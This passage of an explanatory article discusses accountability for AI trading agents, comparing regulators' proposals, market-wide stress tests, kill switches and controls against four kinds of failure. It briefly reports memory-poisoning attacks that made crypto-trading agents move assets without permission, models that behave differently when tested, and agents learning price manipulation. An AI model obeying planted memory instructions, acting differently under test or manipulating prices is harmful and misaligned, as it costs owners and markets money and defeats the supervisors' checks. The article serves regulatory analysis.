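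A credential does not settle who should pay. The AFM would leave responsibility with those who design, deploy, operate, supervise or otherwise benefit from an agent. At a retail broker like Robinhood, that could mean the AI company, the customer and the broker together. If the customer is always the sponsor, the scheme would officially endorse terms that already make the least expert party responsible. Regulators could require the broker or the developer to sponsor retail customers' agents, but some companies would then stop offering agents.

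Criminals can also misuse a genuine agent. The AFM cites research in which attackers planted false instructions in the long-term memory of cryptocurrency-trading agents, so that the agents could transfer assets without permission. In such a case, the sponsor may be the victim.

The scheme also depends on agents trading through brokers and venues that check credentials. The AFM fears that agents might start trading directly with one another instead, and asks whether such a network would need authorisation as a trading venue.

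### Testing the whole market

Identifying every agent would still not show what happens when they act together. Suppose ten funds use similar agents, and each agent sells $100 million of shares once the market has fallen 3 per cent. Each sale pushes the market down another half a percentage point. A fund that tests its agent alone sees a fall of 3.5 per cent. If all ten sell, the fall is 8 per cent, which may set off sales by others.

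In April 2025, an X account with just over 1,100 followers posted a false report of a pause in American tariffs. The S&P 500 then swung from a loss of 4.7 per cent to a gain of 3.4 per cent within minutes. The AFM cites this as an example of how trading models can react to the same information at once, though people could read the post too. It wants firms to test their models for such synchronised behaviour, and supervisors to look at how algorithms interact as well as at individual algorithms.

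The Bank of England already has experience with multi-round stress simulations, in which firms respond to a shock, learn what the others did and respond again. Breeden said that the Bank was working with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's Bundesbank to find out which features of an AI agent's design lead to herding. Their experiment, Project Logos, uses AI agents as portfolio managers in a simulated market.

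These tests could also examine remedies. Breeden suggested building public policy goals into agents' objectives, or creating a market-wide kill switch for a meltdown caused by faulty AI. A kill switch would also trap people who urgently needed to sell, so someone would need the authority to use it and would have to answer for using it wrongly.

A simulation's accuracy depends on how closely its agents match the real ones. Firms may be reluctant to hand over their real agents, the results go out of date when a model changes, and Breeden noted evidence that some models behave differently when tested. Still, a stress test can affect accountability even if it doesn't prevent a crash. In the example, all ten agents did what their owners wanted, so it would be hard to blame any fund for a first crash. A fund that had seen the test results and changed nothing would find it much harder to call the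 next crash unforeseeable.

### Seven changes and four failures

The table shows how each change would likely affect four cases: a faulty installation, as at Knight; a warning that a trader overrides, as at Citigroup; a system that learns to manipulate prices; and a retail customer's agent that misreads an instruction. The entries are judgements, since nobody has tested the seven changes against one another.

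| Change | Faulty deployment | Overridden warning | Learned manipulation | Misread instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code owner and business owner | Identifies who answers; prevents the harm only if the owner checks the installation | Identifies who answers | Identifies who answers, though that person may have broken no law | Little effect if the customer brings the agent |
| Output monitoring | Shortens | Shortens | Shortens, if the monitor recognises the pattern | Seldom helps, because the trades look normal |
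| Limits outside the AI | Shortens, by capping the total | Prevents, if the trader cannot override the limit | Little effect on ordinary-sized orders | Caps the loss |
| Replayable records | Identifies who answers | Identifies who answers | Identifies who released that version | Shows whether the instruction or the agent was at fault |
| Automated supervisor | Shortens | Prevents, if it can hold the order | Shortens, unless it has the same blind spot | May prevent, by comparing the order with the instruction |
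| Agent identification | No effect; the firm is already known | No effect | Identifies the sponsor of orders sent through several brokers | Identifies the customer; prevents orders beyond the agent's authority |
| Market-wide stress test | Little effect | Little effect | May prevent, if the strategy appears in the simulation | May reveal that many agents make the same mistake |

Hard limits are the cheapest and oldest of these tools, and they help most with the two failures that have cost banks and brokers large sums. Learned manipulation is the hardest case. Only the stress test might catch it beforehand, and only if the simulated traders react as real ones would. To deal with it, firms would need to combine a monitor that raises the alarm, an owner with the power to stop the system, and records of who knew what when the alarm went off.

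### Existing rules or new standards?

The FMSB sees no clear need at present for separate rules for AI. Existing rules on model risk and algorithmic trading already cover whatever technique a firm uses, firms know how to apply them, and any legal definition of AI may soon be outdated. The FMSB accepts that firms must keep their controls up to date as systems grow in scale and complexity.

The AFM also holds firms fully responsible under existing law, but wants supervisors to define clear standards of accountability before firms deploy trading agents at scale. Its other priorities are to make reliable, well-governed models the norm, to supervise opaque systems more closely than transparent ones, and to debate whether authorities need further powers when interactions between models disrupt a market. It presents these as subjects for discussion with the industry and other regulators, not as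 draft rules.

About 100 firms completed the full October survey, describing their own practices. Business Quarter reports that 80 per cent of them used agents to support decisions under human control, but only 2 per cent had given any agent broad autonomy. Fewer than one in ten expected agents to execute trades within a year, according to 凤凰网. The FMSB could use these results to argue that there is no emergency in wholesale markets, and the AFM could use them to argue that standards are easiest to set before firms have built their systems.

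The Bank of England has moved towards the AFM's position. Breeden said in June that the existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that more sophisticated ones may be needed. Reuters called this a potential shift after the Bank had insisted for years that existing frameworks were enough (Seers, in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*). In November the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) said recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control agents, whether alone or in groups. The Financial Policy Committee thinks the use of agents in the most important financial functions is still limited. It wants safeguards to grow with the authority firms give agents, and regards liability and compensation as unresolved.

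IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators, recommended in 2021 that regulators require firms to put designated senior managers in charge of AI and to keep monitoring it after deployment. Its March 2025 consultation report examined newer uses and risks but left possible recommendations for later. In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed more detailed guidelines that would apply to all financial institutions and expressly cover AI agents. Under these, boards and senior managers would oversee AI risk, and firms would list their uses of AI and rate each by its impact, complexity and how much the firm relies on it. All three documents predate the American retail agents launched in 2026.

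The FMSB makes a strong case for owners, limits and monitoring inside a trading firm, which existing rules already require in some form. Its case is weaker on identifying agents, because no firm can create a common credential alone, and on retail trading, where customers already use agents. A sponsor rule would also largely avoid the problem of defining AI, since it could apply to any software that can send or cancel an order.
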